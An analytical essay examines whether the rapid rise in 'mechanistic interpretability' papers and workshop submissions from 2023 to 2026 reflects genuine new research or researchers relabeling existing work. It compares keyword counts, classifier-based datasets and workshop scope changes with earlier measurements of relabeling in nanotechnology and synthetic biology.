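The big AI conferences publish complete lists of the papers they accept, so anyone can work out what share of the papers used a label. This makes them better for measuring growth than Scopus or Web of Science. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted labels in 80,814 papers from 2017 to 2025 at five conferences: ACL for language, CVPR for computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for machine learning in general. They found 13 papers on "mechanistic interpretability" in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025.

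A public dataset from 2026 comes closer to counting papers by content. Its makers used a language model to sort every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 by subject, based on its title and abstract and regardless of its keywords. Both projects are relevant to relabeling, though neither was designed to measure it.

### How the keyword count works

Khanbayov and Kurban took each paper's title and, where available, the keywords its authors had supplied. A program called KeyBERT, built on BERT, turned the text and each phrase in it into vectors. It then scored each phrase p by how closely its vector pointed in the same direction as the vector d for the whole text:

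cos(p, d) = (p · d)/(|p| |d|).

A score of 1 means the same direction. To avoid near-duplicates, the program used a rule called maximal marginal relevance. After choosing the best phrase, it looks for the one with the highest value of

(1 − λ) cos(p, d) − λ max cos(p, q),

where q runs over the phrases already chosen and λ sets how much variety counts.

In an invented example with λ = 0.5, "mechanistic interpretability" scores 0.70 and is chosen first. "Interpretability" scores 0.65, but its similarity to the first phrase is 0.90, so its value is 0.325 − 0.45 = −0.125. "Attention heads" scores 0.50 and its similarity to the first phrase is 0.30, so its value is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. The program therefore picks "attention heads" next, and a paper about interpretability is left out of the count for "interpretability".

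Finally, Khanbayov and Kurban matched the phrases to a standard vocabulary, so that variants such as "LLM" and "large language model" could count as one topic. But their ranking of topics still lists "large language model" and "large language models" separately, in first and second place. Variants of "mechanistic interpretability" may also have been counted separately, and a paper about circuits that never uses the phrase is unlikely to be counted.

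### From 27 papers to 100

The count grew 3.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, but the conferences were growing too:

| Year | All papers | "Mechanistic interpretability" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12,121 | 13 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 14,399 | 27 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 100 | 0.51% |

The topic's share of all papers grew about 2.7-fold in the last year. If the number of papers on the topic had grown only as fast as the conferences, there would have been 37 in 2025, so growth in the conferences accounts for about 10 of the 73 extra papers.

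This correction depends on the totals, and one of them looks wrong. Khanbayov and Kurban count 4,547 main-track papers at ACL in 2025, while Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) count 1,978 in *Position*, a critique of explainability research. The other totals agree much better. The two papers' totals for CVPR in 2025 differ by nine, and Khanbayov and Kurban's total for ICLR is one less than the 3,704 papers in the conference's fact sheet (ICLR, 2026).

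With the smaller ACL figure, the total for 2025 drops to 17,231 and the share grows 3.1-fold instead of 2.7-fold. But if the extra ACL papers came from workshops or other side tracks, some of the 100 labelled papers may have come from there too, in which case the true rise would be smaller. The label's share of papers seems to have roughly tripled in a year, from a very low level.

### A forecast of 300 to 500 papers

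Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that MI could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. They argue that pressure to understand large models will grow as people depend on them more. That may be true, but they extrapolated from a count of papers that use the label. That count could rise to the forecast if researchers add the keyword to work they were doing anyway, or fall short if they switch to a newer name.

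Much of the rise could also come from growth in the conferences. ICLR accepted 5,357 papers in 2026, 45% more than the year before. If all five conferences grew at that rate for two years, 100 MI papers would become about 210 with no change in MI's share of papers. To reach 300, the share would then have to rise by about 43% rather than triple.

Their own test of their method is a reason for caution. They say a topic explodes when it reaches at least three times its starting number of papers. Using data up to 2022, they flagged 71 topics that seemed about to explode, and 19 of them (27%) did so by 2025. That is twice the rate for all 223 topics they followed, but most flagged topics did not explode. Contrastive learning, a way of training networks by comparing examples, had been growing fast but peaked at 2.1 times its 2022 count.

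### Did any other topic shrink?

In the same passage, Khanbayov and Kurban remark in passing that MI grew "with no analogous topic declining to compensate", but they don't say which topics they compared. Still, the remark is the nearest thing to a published test of relabeling in MI, because if researchers had only renamed their work, the old name should have lost about as many papers as the new one gained.

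A topic sometimes declines because researchers change what they call it. At ACL, the topic "pre-trained language models" peaked in 2021, and Khanbayov and Kurban write that the broader label for large language models then absorbed it. Most researchers kept studying these models but stopped using the older name.

A decline in papers on a topic doesn't prove relabeling, because it can also reflect a real change in research. At CVPR, papers on neural radiance fields, a way of building 3D scenes from photographs, peaked at 31 in 2023 and then fell as a newer technique, Gaussian splatting, took off. The two techniques represent a scene differently, so this was a change of method. The more important problem for MI is that relabeling need not cause a decline.

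Consider an older topic with D papers in one year. Left alone, it would grow by a factor g, but R of its papers take the new label instead. It ends the next year with gD − R papers, which is fewer than it started with only if

R > (g − 1)D.

The conferences grew by a factor of 1.375 between 2024 and 2025. Even if all 73 extra MI papers had come from one older topic that would otherwise have grown at that rate, the older topic would have shrunk only if it had fewer than 195 papers in 2024. A topic with 300 papers would have grown to 412 without the loss of those 73 papers, and to 339 with it, which is still an increase of 13%.

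If the papers came from several topics, each topic would lose fewer, and the losses would be harder to see. Authors can also keep the keyword "interpretability" and add "mechanistic interpretability", which can raise the second count without lowering the first. However, the program selects for variety, so it may drop one of the two keywords.

Relabeling would most likely have taken papers from the topic "interpretability", which is broad enough to cover nearly everything that researchers might have renamed. At its peak between 2023 and 2025, this topic had 4.4 times as many papers as in 2022. The conferences grew 2.3-fold from 2022 to 2025, so its share of papers roughly doubled.

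This makes it unlikely that the MI papers are just part of a fixed amount of interpretability research. The wider subject was also growing, or at least the use of its keyword was. But the published count can't rule out that growth would have been fivefold or sixfold if nobody had adopted the narrower label.

Some related topics did shrink elsewhere. Graichen and colleagues' review of research on grammar found that pure probing studies fell sharply in 2023, though a change of method explains the fall better than a change of name. The result of the test depends on which topics count as "analogous" to MI, which Khanbayov and Kurban do not specify.

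### Splitting the growth in two

The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues can be used to separate growth in the subject from growth in the use of the name, at least for one year. They began with papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR whose abstracts contained "explainable", "interpretable" or the matching nouns. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick out the 617 that mainly claimed to study explainability and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each, including whether the paper claimed to be mainly about mechanistic interpretability.

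They report the answers as percentages for two successive meetings of each conference. The earlier meetings are NeurIPS 2023, ICML 2023 and ICLR 2024, and the later ones are NeurIPS 2024, ICML 2024 and ICLR 2025. The percentages are precise enough to recover the number of papers behind them, apart from three missing from the total:

| | Earlier meetings | Later meetings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
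| Explainability papers | 244 | 370 | ×1.5 |
| Mainly about MI | 41 | 92 | ×2.2 |
| MI as a share of explainability papers | 17% | 25% | ×1.5 |
| Mainly about feature attribution | 44 | 59 | ×1.3 |

Here the number of explainability papers stands in for M, the number of papers on the subject, and MI's share of them approximates the adoption rate a. Each grew by about half, and multiplied together they give the 2.2-fold rise in MI papers. So on a log scale, about half of that year's growth in MI papers came from an increase in explainability research, and at most the other half came from relabeling.

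The true figure is probably well below that maximum, because newcomers and changes of method also raise the share. Sparse autoencoders, for example, became popular in this period. But the survey included only papers whose abstracts used one of the four keywords, so some of the growth in explainability research may also come from a change of vocabulary.

Feature attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps, gained 15 papers, but its share of the subject fell from 18% to 16%. At NeurIPS, it fell from 21 papers to 14 while MI rose from 20 to 29. That decline could be mistaken for evidence of relabeling, but feature attribution's share hardly changed at the other two conferences, and a drop of seven papers at one conference could be chance. A saliency paper would also need more than a new title to pass as a study of a model's internal parts.

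The survey suggests that the keyword count is much too low. It counts 61 MI papers at the 2024 meetings of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, while Khanbayov and Kurban found 27 that year at those three conferences plus ACL and CVPR. If the survey is right, the keyword method missed more than half, a problem Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call exclusion. Some of the jump to 100 papers in 2025 could then have come from authors adding a keyword they had previously left out of papers whose abstracts already presented the work as MI.

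Moshkovitz and colleagues checked a random sample of 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 22. Since the sample was spread over 20 questions, it probably included only one or two answers about MI. They stress that the model recorded what papers claimed, not what they did. An old-style probing paper presented as mechanistic would count as MI, so the survey is partly a count of labels and partly a count of content.

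They asked the same questions about papers from two other conferences in 2025. MI made up 27% of the interpretability papers at ACL and 8% at CVPR. Olah coined the term for work on image classifiers, but by 2025 it was far more common among language researchers. The counts don't include earlier years, so they don't show how quickly NLP researchers adopted the term.

### Safety papers at three conferences

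The 2026 dataset covers far more papers than the survey. Its makers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort 55,794 papers into four classes: AI safety (risks from advanced or misaligned systems); truthfulness, reliability and XAI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model placed 2,328 papers in the safety class and divided those among 17 areas. Interpretability was the largest area, with 657 papers.

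| Year | Safety papers | All papers accepted | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

In the early 2020s the largest area was adversarial robustness, which studies inputs designed to fool a model. Interpretability overtook it in 2023.

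Between 2023 and 2025, safety papers increased 7.4-fold and papers with the MI keyword 7.7-fold. The similarity suggests that the rise of MI is part of a wider rise in safety research at these conferences. However, safety papers grew fastest in 2024, while papers with the MI keyword grew fastest in 2025. This could be because researchers adopted the label after the work had already appeared, or because interpretability research itself surged late. Most safety papers aren't about interpretability, so a proper comparison would use yearly counts of only those that are.

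### Growth from outside the safety organizations

To find out who was behind the growth, the dataset's makers also searched the first page and acknowledgments of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders, and had a language model check every match. They found such ties in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of the ties, and including those would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

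Nine papers are too few for the 2019 percentage to mean much, but the number of safety papers with no known tie rose from 4 to 804. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which Saphra and Wiegreffe describe as a key way into the field for newcomers, led 48 of the papers over all eight years, more than any other organization on the list. If new researchers account for most of the growth, most of them entered the field some other way.

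Some of the 804 papers are surely relabeling by academics who have changed their vocabulary, but others may be new research on the subject. A university lab that has studied neurons in image models since 2017 has no tie to a safety organization, so if it starts to mention misaligned AI in its abstracts, its papers are counted among the 804. A student who takes up interpretability after reading about it online, and would otherwise have worked on recommendation systems, has no such tie either. Only the student's paper is new research on the subject, but the data don't distinguish it from the lab's.

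A tie to a safety organization doesn't rule out relabeling either, because authors' current employers and funders are a poor guide to their earlier work. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, is acknowledged in 120 papers, and some of its money may have paid for old work under a new name.

### How a new abstract can change the count

A count based on abstracts can still be inflated, though less easily than a count of keywords. For example, a team might train probes on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. In 2021 its abstract might have ended with "Our results make the model's predictions more transparent to users." In 2026 the abstract for the same experiment might end with "Our results are a step towards detecting deception in advanced AI systems." A classifier that sees only the title and abstract could reasonably put the earlier version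 under truthfulness, reliability and XAI and the later one under AI safety.

The dataset's creators call the boundary between these classes inherently fuzzy, and they publish the model's reasoning for each paper so others can check it. They don't report how often a change in wording would change a paper's class.

Reclassifying even a small share of explainability papers as safety papers would have mattered early on, because the safety class started so small. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted 244 explainability papers at the earlier meetings. If one in ten had gained a sentence about misaligned AI and been classed as safety as a result, 24 papers would have moved, compared with 101 safety papers in 2023. The same 24 would have made little difference by 2025, when there were 744 safety papers.

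In terms of the earlier algebra, suppose that a classifier catches a share s of the M papers on a subject, and that a share p of the papers it returns are correct. The content count is then

C = sM/p,

which has the same form as the label count L = aM/p. If authors describe their work in terms that the classifier recognizes more easily each year, s rises and the count grows faster than the research. The advantage of a content count is that s should start higher than a and change less, since a language model can recognize a study of circuits that never mentions "mechanistic interpretability".

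Someone could easily measure the effect of wording by taking a few hundred papers, removing words such as "safety", "alignment" and "mechanistic" along with any sentence about motivation, and running the classifier again. If hardly any papers changed class, the count would be measuring content. If many did, and recent papers changed more often than early ones, part of the 25-fold rise in the safety share would come from a change in how people write abstracts.

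### What a strong test would need

A better version of the shrinking-topic test would use shares of papers instead of raw counts. It would estimate how fast "interpretability" and related keywords would have grown without the new label, then check whether they grew more slowly than that. It would also separate papers with only the old keyword, only the new one, and both. Growth in the group with both would be the best sign that researchers were adding the label to work they already had a name for.

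Keywords alone can't show whether the work changed, so the test would also have to hold the method fixed. This means counting how many papers that train a plain probe and do nothing else to the model used the MI label in 2022, and how many did in 2025. An increase can't come from a change of method, but it could come from newcomers, so the authors' earlier papers matter too. The clearest evidence would be a group that published plain probing papers before 2022 and still does, with "mechanistic" now among its keywords.

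Most of the material is already public. Khanbayov and Kurban released their code and the topic labels for every paper in their collection. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, hosts a collection of accepted ICML papers with each paper's authors, abstract and keywords. In a few weeks, one person could look up the earlier work of everyone who wrote the 100 MI papers of 2025. Relabeling would explain much of the jump from 27 if most of the senior authors had published similar studies under another name, and very little if few had.

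## The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, from 140 to 800 submissions

Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop can be counted without relying on keywords, because anyone who submits a paper accepts the label, whether or not the paper uses the term. The one-day workshop has met three times, each time alongside a large machine learning conference. It received 143 submissions at ICML in July 2024, 320 at NeurIPS in December 2025 and 801 at ICML in July 2026, a 5.6-fold rise in two years. Over the same period the organizers kept the name but changed their description of what belonged there, so part of the rise could be work they would not have invited in 2024.

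### From reverse engineering to internal states

The organizers of the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) described mechanistic interpretability (MI) in their call for papers as "reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by neural networks into human-understandable mechanisms". They listed six kinds of research, including new techniques and close study of individual circuits, and said they would consider anything else that authors could convincingly argue moved the field forward.

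In that call, the organizers treated probing as a competitor to MI. They asked where MI "provides value, in a fair comparison with e.g. linear probing or finetuning baselines", and described representation engineering as a strong "non-mechanistic" baseline. A researcher with a plain probing paper could reasonably have concluded that the workshop was not meant for them.

The wording a year later was much more welcoming. In July 2025 Nanda, writing for the organizers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), invited papers that "advance our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". A plain probe qualifies because this wording doesn't require an algorithm or a cause. The invitation is close to the definition Nanda's team published a few months later in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In August the organizers repeated the invitation and added,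 "we take an expansive view of what furthering the field can mean!"

The day before the deadline, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) went further and welcomed, under the heading "Expanded Scope", "any work that furthers our ability to understand models, even in unconventional ways". Read literally, that includes studies that don't involve looking inside a model. The examples given were "rigorous replications, critiques, open-source tools, datasets, educational materials, and position pieces".

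Most of those examples were not new, since the 2024 organizers had already asked for negative results, software, datasets, coding tutorials and position pieces. Only replications and critiques were newly named, and many critiques would have fit the 2024 invitation for evaluations of existing techniques. The more important change was from reverse engineering to internal states, which the organizers did not announce as a change.

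For the third meeting, the organizers left the definition of the field out of their announcement, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026), and invited work on every side of the subject, whether it offered a technique, a piece of software, a practical use, a test of existing methods or a theory. In the official summary, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno defined the field as "the study of how neural networks function", which would include nearly all interpretability research. They also planned the program around a debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches, in which reverse engineering, the definition of the field in 2024, was now only one side.

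The organizers wanted to draw in older communities from the start. In 2024 they wrote that separate groups in industry and academia were doing similar work with slightly different terminology, and that the workshop should bring them together. Saphra sat on that year's panel. By 2025, according to NeurIPS, the organizers included Wiegreffe; Martin Wattenberg, who had co-written a 2019 study of the geometry of BERT; and Julius Adebayo, who led the best-known critique of saliency maps. To the extent that this outreach worked, it would have led some researchers to relabel their work.

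### What kinds of paper got in

The 2024 prizes suggest that the workshop was already broader in practice than its stated aim. First prize went to a study of how language models arrange categories and hierarchies of concepts in representation space. Second prize went to InversionView, a method for reading information from activations, as probes also do. Third prize went to a paper on testing claims about circuits, and the two honorable mentions went to a critique of counterfactual methods and a way to measure progress on sparse autoencoders.

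The two highest prizes went to work on what activations represent, though none of the five papers is a plain probing, attribution or steering study (steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations). The judges picked the five from 93 accepted papers, so they show what the organizers admired rather than what was typical. None of the five titles contains the word "mechanistic".

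A more random sample comes from a different event with the same label. The New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, NEMI (2025), lists its accepted posters in random order, so the top of the list is a fair draw. Of the first six titles:

- two are about attention, one in language models and one in image generators;
- one is about decoding activations that respond to several unrelated things;
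- one is about the geometry of word embeddings;
- one is about detecting when a language model plans ahead;
- one asks whether the image generator FLUX knows what it is writing.

None of the six titles mentions probing, attribution or steering. But if 30% of all the posters had used those methods, a random sample of six would include none of them about 12% of the time. A paper can also use a method that its title doesn't mention, and researchers often use probes to test whether a model "knows" something.

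Researchers could also submit such papers to other workshops. At ICML in 2025, which did not host the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, one option was a workshop called Actionable Interpretability. Five consecutive titles on its ICML poster list include papers on probing for arithmetic errors, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and internal causal mechanisms. Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the 2020 study of negation in BERT, also co-wrote the paper on causal mechanisms. All four papers would fit the 2025 description of MI. If a group sent a steering paper to Actionable Interpretability in 2025 and a similar one to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in 2026, the second workshop's submission count would rise by one without any change in the group's research.

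Researchers could measure how the workshop's wider description affected which papers were accepted. Hugging Face's *icml 2026* (2026), a public dataset, gives the title, abstract and workshop name for 4,943 workshop papers from that year's conference. Two annotators could check each Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop paper against the 2024 description and then against the 2025 one. The number of papers that fit only the 2025 description would show how much the wider wording had let in.

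### How much a wider scope can add

Suppose that E papers fit a workshop's scope and that authors submit a share r of them. The workshop then receives S = rE submissions, and between two meetings

S₂/S₁ = (E₂/E₁) × (r₂/r₁).

Widening the scope raises E even if nobody does any more research. In Graichen and colleagues' review of work on grammar, counting pure probing studies as mechanistic raised the total roughly 1.7-fold. If the workshop's pool had widened by the same factor and r had stayed the same, submissions would have gone from 143 to about 240, leaving a further 3.3-fold rise to explain. The effect on the workshop was probably smaller, because research on grammar relied on probes more than most interpretability research does.

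The timing also counts against scope as the main cause. Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026) puts submissions to that year's main conference at 23,918. Comparing each workshop with the conference that hosted it gives:

| Meeting | Workshop submissions | Main conference submissions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 143 | About 9,500 | 1.5% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 320 | About 21,600 | 1.5% |
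| ICML 2026 | 801 | 23,918 | 3.3% |

The organizers made their biggest change to the definition between the first two meetings, and over that period the workshop grew no faster than its host conference. An immediate response to the new wording would have shown up in 2025. The workshop then grew 2.5-fold in the seven months to the third meeting, while the host was only about 11% larger than the previous host. A delayed effect is possible, since some of the more than 600 people at the NeurIPS meeting may have seen posters like their own work and decided to submit the next time.

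ICML grew about 2.5-fold between 2024 and 2026. Correcting for that growth leaves a 2.2-fold rise for the workshop. The correction is useful but doesn't really explain the workshop's growth, because whatever made the main conference grow, such as more researchers or faster writing, probably made the workshop grow too.

### Papers that authors can submit twice

The workshop is non-archival, so a paper presented there doesn't count as published and can still be submitted to a conference or journal. At all three meetings, the organizers accepted papers that were under review elsewhere. Because this rule stayed the same, it cannot by itself explain the rise in submissions. But it means that many of the 801 submissions may also appear in conference counts, so adding the two together would count some papers twice.

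One rule did change. In 2024 the organizers refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted, but in 2026 they invited papers from ICML's main program. In the dataset of safety papers at the main conferences, ICLR and ICML accepted 999 in 2026. ICML had a little over half of the two conferences' papers overall, and interpretability made up 28% of safety papers across all years. That suggests roughly 150 interpretability papers at ICML, plus any that the classifier didn't count as safety research. Even if all 150 had also been submitted to the workshop, the other 650 submissions would be twice the NeurIPS total.

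### Papers that take less work to write

AI tools can now run experiments and draft manuscripts, which adds to the submission count separately from relabeling and ordinary growth. The resulting papers are new, but they may take their authors very little work and teach readers very little. AI tools also make relabeling easier, since a chatbot can rewrite the abstract of a probing study for an MI audience in a minute.

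The workshop's program chairs ran every submission from all three meetings through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, and found that such text became more common over time. In 2026, they also rejected 59 of the 801 papers before review because their abstracts were incomprehensible or their references were made up. The detector measures only writing style, so it can't distinguish a careless paper from a careful one whose author used AI to improve the English.

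Single-author papers rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and these tended to contain more AI-generated text than the rest. Single-author papers also increased 13-fold in one year at TMLR, a general machine learning journal, so the rise was not limited to MI. People who were first author on more than one submission accounted for 6% of the papers in 2024 and 19% in 2026, and one person was first author on six.

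These changes explain less of the rise than one might expect:

| Count | 2024 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 143 | 801 | ×5.6 |
| Without single-author papers | About 130 | About 609 | ×4.7 |
| Different first authors | About 138 | 674 to 725 | About ×5 |

The last row is calculated from the shares above. In 2026, about 152 papers came from repeat first authors with two to six papers each, so there were 25 to 76 such authors. Adding the roughly 649 first authors with one paper each gives the range. Prolific individuals therefore account for only a small part of the growth. AI could account for much more, because a team of four can also have a chatbot write its paper. The chairs did not try to separate AI's effect from the others.

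Counting only accepted papers would exclude some of the worst submissions. The rejected papers contained the most AI-generated text, while more than 90% of the spotlight papers, which the organizers chose to highlight, had less than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-generated. But the number of accepted papers depends on space. ICML gave the 2026 workshop room for roughly 200 posters, about twice the 93 papers accepted in 2024, and the organizers accepted further papers as virtual posters to avoid rejecting good work for lack of room.

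### New names, but not necessarily new researchers

At least 530 more people led a submission in 2026 than in 2024. This is the best evidence in the workshop's figures that new researchers entered the field, but someone new to the workshop may have been publishing on the subject for years. Outsiders can check this only for accepted papers, because the workshop, like most venues, doesn't publish the names behind rejected ones. ICLR does, and the workshop's chairs have proposed that other venues follow, so that authors take more care over what they submit. This would also let outsiders check how many of the 801 papers came from established researchers.

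Between 2024 and 2025, Khanbayov and Kurban's keyword count grew 3.7-fold, while submissions to the workshop grew 2.2-fold. This difference weakly suggests that established researchers were adopting the label, since adding the keyword to work they were already doing would raise the keyword count without affecting workshop submissions. However, Khanbayov and Kurban's method probably missed many papers, so the 3.7-fold figure may be partly an error.

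The rise from 143 to 801 submissions is good evidence that many more people want to present their work as mechanistic interpretability, but weak evidence that the amount of research grew nearly sixfold. The host conference's growth alone matches a factor of 2.5, and AI-assisted writing accounts for an unknown part of the rest. The rise also doesn't show that relabeling was the main cause, because the steepest growth came after the organizers had widened their definition, and nobody has checked what the new authors were publishing before.

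## How relabeling was measured in nanotechnology and synthetic biology

Nanotechnology and synthetic biology both grew fast under fashionable new names and drew in scientists who already worked in chemistry, materials science or biology. None of the several teams that studied this growth seems to have quantified relabeling itself, but they did measure most of what an estimate would need: how many papers belonged to the field regardless of label, how many used its name, and how many authors were new. Their methods can be combined to test for relabeling in mechanistic interpretability.

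### Who took up the word "nanotechnology"

Nanotechnology deals with materials and devices measured in nanometres (billionths of a metre). In a 2016 Slate essay, an insider recalls that chemists, physicists and materials scientists became "nanotechnologists" almost overnight, at least in public, and quotes a scientist who called the word nanotechnology "a 14-letter fast-track to funding". This is one person's memory, much like the accounts of NLP researchers who took up "mechanistic".

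Grodal (2018), in *Field Expansion and Contraction*, studied the change more systematically by following five communities from the early 1980s to 2005. For an earlier talk, *Categorizing a Field* (2009), Grodal drew on 77 interviews, 25 periods of observation and 12,774 articles. Futurists, government officials and venture capitalists promoted the label, and the officials and investors had money to offer. Scientists and entrepreneurs did not create the label and were not the first to adopt it.

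According to Grodal, the futurists and officials first widened the field's boundaries to attract resources. Those resources drew in scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers, who claimed membership and widened the field further. The expansion threatened the original groups' identity and access to money, so they narrowed the boundaries again. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has so far only widened its scope. If its organizers narrowed that scope, submissions could fall without any drop in research.

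Individual careers give more direct evidence. *Is there a first mover advantage in science?* combined publication records with a survey of 495 nanotechnology researchers and found that scientists were more likely to enter the field early if they were already established in their "mother-discipline". This fits relabeling and a change of research equally well, since an established chemist is also well placed to start something new.

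### Counting papers that lack the word

Measuring a label's adoption rate requires finding the relevant papers that don't use it. Porter, Youtie and Shapira (2008) worked on this problem in *Refining search terms for nanotechnology*, and Wang, Porter and colleagues (2019) extended the resulting search to nine parts in *Updating a Search Strategy to Track Emerging Nanotechnologies*. One part finds any word that begins with "nano". Others search for terms such as "quantum dot" and "graphene", or include whole journals.

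For each doubtful term, Wang and colleagues read about 20 abstracts. "Atomic layer deposition" appeared in 8,889 records that a search for "nano" words had missed, but only 2 of the 20 they read were about nanotechnology, so they left the term out. For "2D materials", 14 of the 20 were about nanotechnology, so they included the term when the record also contained a word such as "film" or "polymer". They also removed false hits such as NaNO₂ (sodium nitrite) and the film *Nanook of the North*.

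The full search returned about 2.31 million records from 1991 to 2017. Of these, 1.51 million contained a "nano" word, so about 35% of the records counted as nanotechnology lacked the obvious label.

*Measuring the development of a common scientific lexicon in nanotechnology* (Arora, Youtie and colleagues, 2013) used an earlier version of this search to track the label over time. The share of papers with a "nano" word rose from under 10% in the early 1990s to nearly 80% by 2010. This share is the closest measure in either field to the adoption rate *a*. An eightfold rise in *a* would multiply the label count by eight even if nothing else changed.

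Not all of that rise was relabeling. "Nanotube" is the name of an object, so a chemist who began to study nanotubes would use a "nano" word without renaming anything. Arora and colleagues conclude that they cannot fully separate the influence of policy and society on the vocabulary, but that its growth also had scientific causes. Their method probably also overstates the adoption rate, because the search finds every paper with a "nano" word but finds other papers only if they contain a chosen term or appear in a chosen journal.

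Garcia Martinez and Mathur (2012), in *Impact of Nanotechnology on Chemistry*, looked for the nanotechnology label in chemistry journals. Its share of papers rose from 12% in 1996–97 to 26% in 2006–07. By then it exceeded 50% in the journal *Chemistry of Materials* but was around 10% in organic, environmental and medicinal chemistry. Many organic molecules are about a nanometre across, so organic chemists could have claimed the label too. Most didn't, which suggests that the label spread mainly where the research had changed or where the label already fitted well.

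### Newcomers to synthetic biology

Synthetic biology applies engineering methods to the design of living things. For *Mapping the Emergence of Synthetic Biology* (2016), Raimbault, Cointet and Joly searched Web of Science for the field's name and 11 related terms, such as "minimal genome". They found 4,605 publications by 11,348 authors.

They then checked how many of each year's authors had never appeared in the collection before. Newcomers made up 89% of authors in 2004 and 70% (2,133 of 3,044) in 2014. These figures don't rule out relabeling, because "newcomer" here means only new to the collection. A biologist who had spent 20 years altering bacteria to make useful chemicals would count as a newcomer on first using one of the 12 search terms. The share of newcomers also tends to fall as a collection ages, because everyone is new in its first year.

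The evidence of relabeling came from the references. Raimbault and colleagues took the 100 works that the collection cited most and linked any two that often appeared in the same reference list. A clustering program sorted them into groups, which the researchers combined into four approaches:

- biobrick engineering, which builds genetic circuits from standard parts;
- genome engineering, which synthesizes or redesigns whole genomes;
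- protocell creation, which tries to build simple cells from scratch;
- metabolic engineering, which alters microbes to produce fuels, drugs and other chemicals.

Genome and metabolic engineering were also established fields. Raimbault and colleagues write that some research in these fields was "being relabeled as SynBio", but they don't estimate how much. Their best example is the use of engineered microbes to produce a precursor of the malaria drug artemisinin. The researchers had used classical metabolic engineering, but people often cited the work as a success for synthetic biology, which made the new field's promises more believable.

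The researchers also studied the careers of about 30 highly influential authors. They looked at companies, patents and policy reports, but not at what these people had published before joining the field.

### Four definitions, one database

Shapira, Kwon and Youtie (2017), in *Tracking the emergence of synthetic biology*, tried to include papers that never use the field's name. They started with 401 articles that expert indexers at PubMed had filed under synthetic biology, extracted candidate terms from the abstracts, added others from earlier studies, and calculated a noise ratio for each:

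NR = (share of 1,000 random papers with the term)/(share of the 401 articles with the term).

They dropped any term with a ratio above 0.1. For example, a term found in 20% of the 401 articles and 3% of the random papers would have a ratio of 0.15 and be rejected. They also added papers from specialist journals and special issues.

They then compared their definition with three others, using the same database and years, 2000 to 2015. Oldham and colleagues had used only four phrases, all versions of "synthetic biology" or "synthetic genome". Hu and Rousseau had included older subjects such as protein engineering and metabolic engineering.

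| Definition | Articles found |
|---|---|
| Oldham and colleagues | 2,384 |
| Raimbault and colleagues | 2,764 |
| Shapira and colleagues | 5,806 |
| Hu and Rousseau | 18,174 |

If the four-phrase search is used as the label count, about 41% of the field used the label under Shapira and colleagues' definition of the field, and about 13% under the broadest definition. The number of researchers who could have relabeled their work varies just as widely.

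The method used for synthetic biology has a weakness that a study of mechanistic interpretability should avoid. PubMed had no category for synthetic biology until 2011, so the 401 articles that supplied the search vocabulary all date from 2011 to 2014. A search based on that vocabulary may miss papers from 2000 that described similar work in older words. This could account for some of the measured growth from about 170 publications a year in 2000–2005 to over 1,200 in 2015.

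### When funding falls

If researchers adopt a label to get funding, some should drop it when the funding ends. *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a scientist's blog post, asks whether nanoscientists would go back to being chemists and physicists if the big funding programmes ended. The author's first reaction was that nothing would change, because scientists would simply relabel their work again.

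US funding cuts have provided only a mild test of whether researchers drop the nanotechnology label when funding falls. By 2018, US funding for most of the large nanotechnology centres had ended, and the government's 2019 request of $1.4 billion was 5% below the estimate for the year before. Wang and colleagues found that nanotechnology publications still grew strongly worldwide, though more slowly in the US. Other countries, including China, had kept up their spending. The count also includes papers without a "nano" word, so it can't show whether American researchers had begun to drop the label. Comparing the rates at which American and Chinese authors adopted the label over those years would be more informative.

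A label can also outlast the funding that spread it. Rip and Voß observe in *Umbrella Terms* that nanotechnology became an institution under its own name, while sustainability research did so only partly, if at all, because several labels competed. Researchers who publish in journals with "nano" in their titles have a reason to keep using the word regardless of funding.

### A test for mechanistic interpretability

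A brief search found no published study that traces the earlier work of mechanistic interpretability authors. Such a study could adapt the methods used in nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

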